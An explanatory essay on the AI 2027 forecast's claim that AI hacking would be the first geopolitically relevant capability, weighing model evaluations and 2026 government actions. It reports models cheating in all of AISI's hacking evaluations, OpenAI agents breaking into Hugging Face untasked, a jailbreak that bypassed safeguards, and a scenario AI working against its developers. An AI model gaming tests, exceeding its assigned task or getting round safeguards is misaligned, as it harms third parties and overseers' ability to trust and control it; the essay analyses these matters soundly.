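# The AI 2027 claim that cyberwarfare will be the first geopolitically relevant AI capability

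## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a long, mostly month-by-month story about how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 into the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it as a forecast on 3 April 2025. In the story, an American and a Chinese company race to build more capable AI, their governments join in, and the two countries move toward war. On 8 April, Alexander posted a list of what he had learned from working on it. He wrote that hacking would be among the first AI skills to matter between states, that it would frighten people sooner than AI-assisted bioterrorism, and that this fear would push governments to get involved in a field that private companies had largely run by themselves.

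### Who wrote the scenario, and how

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. He used to work on governance at OpenAI, and in 2021 he wrote a forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that held up well enough to make people want a sequel. Lifland tops the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting program at RAND, the American policy research institute. Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean forecasts the production of AI chips. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, these four wrote the content and Alexander volunteered to rewrite it "in an engaging style". Alexander, a well-known blogger, announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and took no credit there for the forecast itself. So the claim about hacking, at least in its explicit form, comes from the team's writer rather than one of its forecasters.

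AI 2027 was written one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until the story reached an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario relies on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI in the story speeds up AI research, so progress departs from those lines, and AI 2027 says its uncertainty grows. The claim about hacking spans that boundary. AI's hacking skill grows in the period that AI 2027 considers better grounded, but the government reacts to it just after that period ends.

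AI 2027 also drew on comments from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which eight to fourteen participants spend four hours acting out the arrival of advanced AI. The project has since run more than 30 of these exercises and reports that "There are always cyberattacks". This is weak support for the claim. Each exercise opens in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has already stolen it. Because the players start with a successful theft between rival powers, they can hardly show whether hacking would have set those powers against each other.

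In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), Kokotajlo called AI 2027 a "scenario forecast", meaning the one possible future, among many, that seemed likeliest to the team. In August 2026 he explained to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that at each step the team had picked what they thought was the most likely continuation. Even if each guess is sensible, the whole sequence can be improbable. The dates are even less certain. The team considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match humans across the board, but their median estimates were later, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A fair test of the claim should therefore give more weight to the order of events than to their dates.

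AI 2027 has two endings, which split in the autumn of 2027, when researchers at the leading American company find signs that its newest AI is working against them. A committee of executives and officials votes 6–4, in one ending to press on and in the other to slow down. In both endings the company goes on to build superintelligence, which AI 2027 defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. If the committee presses on, AI kills nearly all of humanity in 2030. If it slows down, a small group of people keeps control. Nearly all the events related to hacking happen before the vote, so the claim does not depend on which ending a reader finds more believable.

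### What Alexander wrote

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* makes the claim under the heading "Cyberwarfare as (one of) the first geopolitically relevant AI skills". Because of the words "one of", the claim would still hold if another skill became geopolitically relevant at about the same time. Alexander introduces his list of takeaways as "my opinions only" and warns that the rest of the team does not necessarily endorse them.

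Under the heading he predicted that AI would scare people with hacking "before it scares people with bioterrorism or whatever", citing progress in coding, the lack of any need for laboratory supplies, and the number of hackers in the world. He also predicted that if AI mastered cyberwarfare, there would be "intense pressure for government to step in". He outlined who would gain and lose from that pressure, and listed open-source AI among the losers. In practice, open-source AI mostly means open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained AI, and anyone who has them can run the model. The weights of an open-weight model are available for anyone to download, run and modify.

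He uses "hacking" and "cyberwarfare" more or less interchangeably, although criminals also hack, and only states or people working for them wage war. Both words involve offensive cyber capability, the ability to break into computer systems to spy, steal, disrupt or destroy. He doesn't define "geopolitically relevant". A workable reading is that a skill becomes geopolitically relevant when it leads governments to change how they act toward other states, or toward their own AI companies with other states in mind. For example, a wave of AI-assisted fraud would frighten many people but wouldn't meet that standard.

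Alexander was more confident about the claim in some places than in others. In Astral Codex Ten's launch announcement, the US government wakes up in early 2027 "potentially after seeing" what AI could do in cyberwarfare. On Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast released the same day as the scenario, he was more definite, saying that the moment when the government becomes extremely impressed "starts with cyber warfare". Kokotajlo then complicated the causal story by adding that the company deliberately wakes up the president with alarming demonstrations, so that it can lobby for less red tape and perhaps for obstacles to its competitors. On that account, officials are responding both to a threat and to a company that has chosen which threat to show them.

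By the summer of 2026, Alexander counted the prediction as a success. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he credited AI 2027 with foreseeing "something like the fight over Fable" (Fable is an Anthropic model). His footnote quotes the cyberwarfare passage from April 2025 as support, without its closing sentences about biosafety. But that passage comes from his own post, where he spoke only for himself, so the whole team can be credited with the prediction only if it also appears in the scenario.

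### How the scenario tells it

The claim is spread over about two years of AI 2027's plot. AI 2027 invents a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real firms. In late 2025 OpenBrain finishes training a model called Agent-1. The training is meant to make the model good at writing code and browsing the web, but it also turns out to "make it a good hacker".

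In the scenario's next sentence, Agent-1 could also give "substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". OpenBrain assures the government that the model will refuse malicious requests, and the issue does not come up again for a year and a half. AI therefore gains the abilities to hack and to help with bioweapons at the same time in the scenario, but they cause alarm at different times.

In the current web text of *AI 2027*, the Defense Department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" its contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis, and research and development. In the PDF edition (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the department only "quietly begins contracting" with the company. Both versions list cyber work as one of three purposes. The web wording implies an existing relationship, which makes it a slightly weaker starting point for a story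 in which hacking brings the government in.

In the decisive scene, set in February 2027, OpenBrain presents its next model, Agent-2, to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are "most interested in its cyberwarfare capabilities". Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, "searching for and exploiting weaknesses faster than defenders can respond". The most valuable of these weaknesses are zero-days, software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. The Defense Department sees a critical advantage, and AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. According to a note in the PDF, first place goes to whatever crisis is going on at the time.

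After the briefing, someone raises nationalization and a staffer drafts a memo with the options, but the president takes the advice of tech executives and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract. The briefing makes the government pay more attention, but military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team only after China steals Agent-2's weights later the same month.

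Bioweapons come up again in July 2027, when an outside evaluator trains a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, further on public data about biological weapons and finds it "scarily effective" at instructing amateurs. The government now believes that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. This happens five months after the briefing on Agent-2, and here the plot matches Alexander's ordering exactly. In August the White House gets a second and much bigger shock when it realizes that AI is doing most of the work of improving AI. Hacking is by then one of several worries, as officials start asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and the Pentagon gets orders to plan strikes on Chinese datacenters.

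China's government commits itself earlier and for a different reason. In mid-2026, well before the February briefing in Washington, its leader starts to nationalize Chinese AI research because hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race toward general-purpose AI. Chinese hackers are active in this part of the scenario, but fear of AI hackers plays no role in his decision. So even in AI 2027's own account, hacking brings in at most one of the two governments that matter most.

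### Three claims in one

Taken together, the post and the scenario contain three claims, which are easy to run together:

1. Hacking skill arrives early. AI becomes alarming as a hacker before it becomes alarming in other ways that states care about, bioweapons above all.
2. Hacking brings governments in. It is the reason, or a main reason, why they start to supervise, restrict or enlist AI companies.
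3. Hacking destabilizes relations between great powers, and does so before AI has transformed the economy.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. AI could become very good at hacking while governments focus on chips and jobs. Governments could intervene because they fear AI hacking, yet find that AI helps defenders as much as attackers and leaves the balance between states unchanged. Or relations between the US and China could worsen over AI for reasons that have little to do with hacking. Informed readers do accept some of these claims and doubt others. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, went through the scenario period by period in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He expected worse information security than the scenario depicts and fiercer competition, with a scarier China, but less "waking up". He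 roughly agrees that there will be a dangerous rivalry, but doubts that governments will take proper notice.

The claim about great powers has the weakest link to hacking. Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that AI could produce a dangerous standoff between the United States and China, but he did so under a separate heading, "A period of potential geopolitical instability", and based the argument on superintelligence, not hacking. He argued that a country about to lose the race to superintelligence has reason to do something desperate first, much like a country whose enemy is about to get nuclear weapons. In the earlier launch announcement, he had written of AI as a possible "decisive strategic advantage in cyberwarfare", meaning an edge no rival could make up, but in the later post he reserved the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for superintelligence.

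The plot of AI 2027 connects the two. February 2027 begins with a briefing about hacking, followed by the theft of Agent-2, retaliatory American cyberattacks on DeepCent, and American and Chinese military movements around Taiwan. Superintelligence is still ten months away at that point. The economy has changed little, apart from a bad job market for junior programmers and a booming stock market, and the robot factories don't come until 2028. A reader who goes through these events in order will naturally conclude that AI hacking started the crisis.

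In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the risk of war between the United States and China does not seem to depend on cyberwarfare. By December 2027, both sides have secured their systems so thoroughly that the AI Futures Project describes them as being in a "cyberwarfare deadlock". China still considers going to war, because it fears that OpenBrain, which has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, may soon build a lead that nobody can close.

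## Why would AI become dangerous at hacking first, and did it?

Alexander gives three reasons for expecting hacking to frighten people first. AI is improving quickly at coding, so it should learn to hack sooner. Hacking also requires no laboratory supplies, so little stands between having the skill and using it. Once a model has written a working attack, most of the job is done, whereas a person following its instructions for growing a virus would still need equipment, materials and practice. Finally, there are more hackers than would-be terrorists, so more people will try to use the skill once they can get it.

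Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten that this order would be lucky for biosafety, because governments would have to face hard questions about AI security when AI mastered hacking, and some regulation might already exist by the time AI could produce bioweapons. He added that AI 2027 takes no position on whether an early bioterrorist might succeed through luck and a little help from a mediocre model. A small biological attack before any major AI hacking incident therefore wouldn't contradict the scenario, although it could well contradict his own prediction about what scares people first.

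### Why hacking suits AI

A computer can often check whether a hack worked, which is a further advantage that Alexander doesn't list. AI companies improve their models' coding by setting them huge numbers of problems and rewarding successful attempts, and this is easiest when no human has to do the marking. Much of hacking can also be checked automatically. For *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) relied on a tool that detects when a program misuses its memory. With such a tool, an earlier model found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. No comparable tool can confirm that a recipe for a pathogen works, so someone has to test it in a laboratory.

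Attempts are also cheap, and many copies of a model can work at once. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy a different file to search. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The run that found the worst flaw cost under $50, although nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. These advantages are greatest when attackers have their own copy of the target and can crash it as often as they like. On someone else's live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

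### What AI 2027 forecast

The scenario's numbers for hacking come from a supplement, *Security Forecast*, by Dean (2025), who co-wrote the scenario. Dean used Cybench, a set of 40 problems from four professional-level hacking competitions, in which contestants break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The fastest human teams needed between two minutes and 25 hours per problem. Dean estimated that the best American model could solve 40% of the problems in December 2024, given ten tries at each and no more money than human contestants would cost. He then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off as the score nears its maximum. From this he projected a score of 80% in December 2025 and 100% by December 2026.

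Dean converted the score into a hacking horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long a top five-person team would take. Competition problems are better specified than real hacking jobs, so he treated solving all the problems of a given length as equivalent to succeeding at half of real jobs. Organizers also guarantee that a solution exists, whereas a team on a real job might have to try about five equally long approaches. Dean therefore divided the length by five, a factor he guessed rather than measured. An AI that solves the 25-hour problems gets a horizon of 5 hours.

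Cybench has no harder problems after that point. For 2027, Dean assumed that hacking skill would grow in step with how much AI speeds up AI research.

| OpenBrain's best model | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench score | 40% | 80% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Hacking horizon | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
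| Speed-up of AI research | 1.05× | 1.3× | 2× | 5× | 25× | 1,000× |

Dean also restated the horizon as a number of human hackers. In August 2027 it is 400 hours for a team of five, or 400 × 5 = 2,000 person-hours. Divided by an eight-hour day, that is a day's work for 250 top hackers. Divided by 200 hours, it is a month's work for 10 of them. (Dean calls the 200 hours a work week in one place and a month in another, but a week has only 168 hours.)

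The figures for 2027 are the weakest part of the forecast. The horizon grows 80-fold between December 2026 and August 2027. That growth comes entirely from the assumption that AI will be making AI research 25 times faster, not from data on hacking. The conversion into human hackers is also too generous by Dean's own definition. He counts an AI as equivalent to a team if it can do 95% of the team's tasks, but he calculates the team's size from a horizon at which the AI fails half the time. He also assumes that the advantages and drawbacks of larger teams cancel out, though he says he is unsure how to model them.

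The path up to 2026 matters more for Alexander's claim, and it has held up rather well. Going from 10 minutes to 5 hours in two years means doubling about every 4.9 months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks a similar quantity. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking task models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI's estimate was 8 months. The growth rates can be compared, but the task lengths can't, because AISI times single experts, requires 80% success and caps the computation a model may use. Neither series shows whether AI would become dangerous at hacking before bioweapons, since Dean made no matching forecast for biology.

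### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and published the evaluation by Carlini and colleagues. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model, in effect, to "find a security vulnerability in this program". The model first ranked the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Copies of the model then read the code, ran the program to check for suspected bugs, and wrote up what they found, with a demonstration attack. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important.

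The model found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine remotely. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports back the range that has arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of this range but not the start. An attacker could choose a start about two billion positions away, which made the arithmetic overflow, so OpenBSD treated the number as both below one limit and above another. It then tried to write to an invalid memory address and crashed.

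To attack through a flaw, a hacker also needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Given flaws in Firefox that its predecessor had found, it produced working exploits 181 times, while the predecessor had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. The model failed at some tasks. For example, it found a flaw in software that isolates cloud customers from one another but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

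Outsiders could check little of this at first, because Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that vendors had yet to fix, which were more than 99% of them. Anthropic had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. Some critics still thought the claims were marketing. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that one showcase flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, was a textbook error that MIT had fixed in its own version of the code in 2007. The model may have remembered the fix, and all eight open-weight models in an outside test could spot the flaw too. This is a fair objection to treating the find as evidence of skill at discovering flaws, but flyingpenguin concedes that Anthropic was showing off the multi-stage attack the model wrote, not the detection. Epoch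 AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks to see whether the model was overhyped and judged it a major advance in developing exploits. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the model's ability to combine exploits into complete attacks "concerned us most".

The evaluation is good evidence for Alexander's point about coding. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". AI 2027 had described Agent-1's hacking in almost the same way. This is a company's account of its own training, but AISI's data are consistent with it. AISI notes that its doubling time for hacking is close to the one for software tasks in general, which it puts at 4.2 months based on results from METR, a nonprofit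 that measures how long AI can work unaided. AI's hacking ability appears to have improved at about the same pace as its coding ability.

### Networks without defenders

AISI tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by having it attack a simulated company network. In April it used a network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. By May a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones three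 times.

AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

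All these tests made things easier for the attacker. In April and May the models began with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and they were not penalised for actions that would have triggered an alert. In December OpenAI's safeguards were off, there was again no security team, and a set-up error gave the model extra access at the start. AISI wrote in April that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. In July it also reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes raw scores harder to interpret. However, performance was still improving when models reached the computation limit in the spring tests, so an attacker with a larger computing budget might have done better.

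Results on real products are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Many real systems are badly defended, though. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. The lack of defenders in AISI's tests is therefore a serious problem for predicting attacks on a bank or a military network, but less of one for predicting attacks on a small firm.

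Actual attacks are the best test of Alexander's point about the number of hackers, and they came late. In early November 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed over a thousand flaws in a month, but that experts had seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency found that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

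The delay makes sense if most hackers have to wait for open-weight models. AISI found that the best of these performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, but it warned that they might take longer to match Mythos Preview's jump. So the large number of hackers probably affects how much harm AI hacking eventually causes, but it can't explain the alarm in April, which began with a company's own tests of a model that few outsiders could use.

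### Early or late?

The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions a few weeks before Mythos Preview appeared. AI Futures' *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. On one standard coding benchmark, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a forecast of 85%. The speed-up of AI research, which drives Dean's figures for 2027, was also behind the scenario. The team judged hacking qualitatively. It said AI seemed very strong as an assistant to human hackers, but it was unclear how good AI was alone, a question the April evaluation largely settled.

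Whether hacking came early or late depends on which of the scenario's fictional models one compares with Mythos Preview. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario's timelines, compares it with Agent-1 in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025, which would make the real capability a few months late. FutureSearch also sees a resemblance to Agent-2 in January 2027, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but it thinks Mythos Preview fell short of Agent-2's ability to survive and copy itself on its own. Some people who track the scenario's predictions compare Mythos Preview with Agent-2 on hacking alone and conclude that hacking arrived about a year early.

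Dean's forecast for December 2026 was a horizon of 5 hours for a team of five, or 25 person-hours. If AISI's 20 hours for The Last Ones means one expert's time, then by May a model was completing a task of nearly that size in more than half its attempts, about seven months ahead of the forecast. The comparison is rough and may overstate the model's ability, because the task involved a single undefended network with a planted way in. Still, AI hacking seems to have advanced on or ahead of schedule while AI progress as a whole ran behind. The claim is about which capability comes first, so this matters more than whether any date was right.

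### Did biology come first?

The main objection is that, judging by the companies' own safety thresholds, AI became dangerous in biology first. The AI 2027 team notes in its grading that OpenAI had moved to "High" for biological risk, the level of its safety framework that calls for stronger safeguards, and that Anthropic had moved to ASL-3, its equivalent. Both steps came in 2025, months before Mythos Preview, and AI Futures mentions no such step for hacking.

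In Alexander's defense, he was predicting what would scare people, and few people outside the field notice when a company changes its internal risk level. A company may also change the level as a precaution, because it can no longer rule out that a model would help an amateur, rather than because it has seen a model do so. Reading the prediction as being about fear fits what he wrote, and AI 2027 gives Agent-1 both abilities at once and separates only when people become alarmed about them. But this reading also makes the prediction harder to test, since Alexander didn't say who had to be scared or how much, and the staff who set these thresholds could count. Specialists had worried about both dangers for some time. By May 2024, AISI was already testing models for hacking and for chemical and biological knowledge.

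Mythos Preview improved less at helping with biology than at hacking. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report, the model had probably crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. Experts who probed it gave a median rating of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, and none gave the top rating. In a trial, people who planned virology work with the model's help made an average of 4.3 critical errors per plan, down from 6.6 with its predecessor. The number of working Firefox exploits, by comparison, rose from two to 181.

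Evidence that AI can hack is also more convincing than evidence that it can help make biological weapons. A software company that receives a working exploit can run it and watch its own product fail. Nobody will build a pathogen to test a model's instructions, so the evidence on biology consists of ratings, error counts and expert judgment. Alexander gave the fact that hacking needs no laboratory supplies as one reason AI hackers would do harm sooner. So far, that fact has mattered more because it lets researchers demonstrate the danger in full without hurting anyone.

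## Was hacking what drew governments into AI?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander expected the pressure on governments to step in, once AI mastered cyberwarfare, to have four effects:

1. Open-source AI would suffer, because governments would restrict it unless developers could guarantee that nobody could train the models to hack.
2. People who want to pause AI would lose ground, because others would answer that "we can't let China's army of auto-hackers get ahead of ours".
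3. For AI companies the effect would be ambiguous. He didn't expect full nationalization, but he thought they would end up in the same category as uranium miners and Middle Eastern fertilizer factories, whose ordinary products can also go into weapons.
4. Biosafety would benefit from rules first made with hacking in mind.

The chain holds only if governments acted because of hacking, not just after AI got better at it. The United States is a good test because its government was so unwilling to regulate AI. President Trump campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, then did so. Axios describes opposition to AI regulation as a cornerstone of his AI agenda.

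### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about defending computer systems. Agencies must protect their own networks, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI.

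The order's provisions on AI models also depend on hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, and other agencies must develop a classified way to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model's skill in biology does not affect this decision. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says explicitly that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

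So the official reason was hacking. The timing is consistent with that, though a government's stated reason may not be its real one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by the end of June the company had spent ten weeks working with officials as they developed the approach in the order, which means the work began about two weeks after the Mythos Preview announcement. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attacks how the administration has used its power, but it also traces the order to Mythos and its hacking abilities.

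### What officials had heard

On 11 June Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him this. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. This is a small example of Alexander's chain, in which an alarming feat of hacking is followed by a demand for regulation.

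Warner's remark was second-hand, though, and probably exaggerated. The systems' owners had arranged the tests with Anthropic. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said the model had identified certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take the words literally, and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

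More than 100 security experts and executives also played down the model. In a letter reported by the Associated Press, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were asking the government to lift restrictions on Anthropic, and many of them use AI models in their own work, so they had some interest in making the danger look ordinary. It doesn't matter much who was right, because Alexander predicted fear and pressure, and an exaggeration can frighten officials. But the remark can't explain the executive order, which Trump had signed nine days earlier.

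On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) said that advanced models would transform both attack and defense, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning was entirely about cyber risk, as one would expect from cyber security agencies, and it addressed the leaders of organizations rather than AI companies. The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a summary by Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, tells leaders to strengthen basic security, reduce their exposure and make cyber risk part of their strategy. The warning is good evidence that five governments were alarmed, but not that they were getting involved in AI.

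### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The strongest intervention came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the two versions of one new model three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Britain's AISI was among those who lost access, according to Straight Arrow.

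The government's letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so the reason has to come from other accounts, many of them anonymous. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of 11 June about a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and the letter arrived that evening.

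The jailbreak was about hacking. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, which wanted to be sure that the national security apparatus was "hardened enough" first. Cyber security also shaped how the controls were lifted. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July.

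Amazon's discovery was not very dangerous. Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic was not neutral, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report and also thought that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Officials may simply have been too frightened to wait for a careful assessment, and they may also have had another motive.

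### Was it a feud?

By June the administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but it insisted on limits to how the military could use its models. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* lists domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons among the points of conflict. According to FutureSearch, in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation normally reserved for companies connected to foreign adversaries, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. A federal judge blocked the designation and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

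Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues on this basis that officials were probably "not that seriously spooked by the model" and were using the law to punish a company they disliked. If so, what happened on 12 June is weak evidence that hacking drew governments into AI.

The treatment of OpenAI counts against the view that the administration was singling Anthropic out. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic refused, yet on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. Lee (2026) drew the same conclusion from this in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. OpenAI said that such government vetting should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July.

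Little is publicly known about GPT-5.6, however. OpenAI's announcement said the release was limited because the government had requested it, and did not cite a particular danger as the reason. We can only infer that the concern was hacking, but the inference is reasonable given the order's cyber threshold and what the official had told Axios about models at Mythos's level. The feud may still explain why the two companies fared so differently. Anthropic says that officials gave it 90 minutes to take down models already on the market, while OpenAI got to preview its plans and negotiate. The Center for American Progress suggests instead that OpenAI may have been more careful because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

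### Had governments already stepped in?

A different objection is that hacking came too late to be the first geopolitically relevant AI capability. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, largely to keep them from helping China's military. Armed forces were already using AI by then. The Pentagon's Project Maven, started in 2017, used it to identify objects in drone footage, and such systems later helped choose targets. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also came to a head about two months before Mythos Preview appeared.

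Alexander's defenders can reply that he was writing about AI skills. Chips are not a skill, and militaries routinely adopt useful tools, including software for reading images. This reply accounts well for Project Maven. It also accounts for the dispute with Anthropic, which was about what a supplier would let its customer do and involved no new ability that had alarmed anyone.

The reply is less convincing for chips. Washington restricted them because of what China might do with the AI systems they make possible, and the controls changed how the two countries treat each other. That is geopolitically relevant in any ordinary sense. The Biden administration later wrote a rule that would have put export controls on model weights too, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. Hacking was already one of several worries. *What's Next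 for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note on the rule by the law firm Jenner & Block, mentions cyber capabilities alongside weapons development.

Governments had entered AI before any model was a good hacker, so "first" is true only in a narrow sense. Hacking seems to be the first demonstrated skill, as opposed to an expected one, that made the American government interfere with the release of AI products. It did so even though the administration had recently been removing rules of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. No person had told them to attack it, which gave governments a reason for alarm that the claim did not cover.

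### How the four effects turned out

Alexander's predictions about the companies were his most accurate. Nobody nationalized them, but the government regulated Anthropic's models under the sort of law that normally covers sensitive goods, and OpenAI waited for approval before a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice become preapproval. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, published an argument that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs them money.

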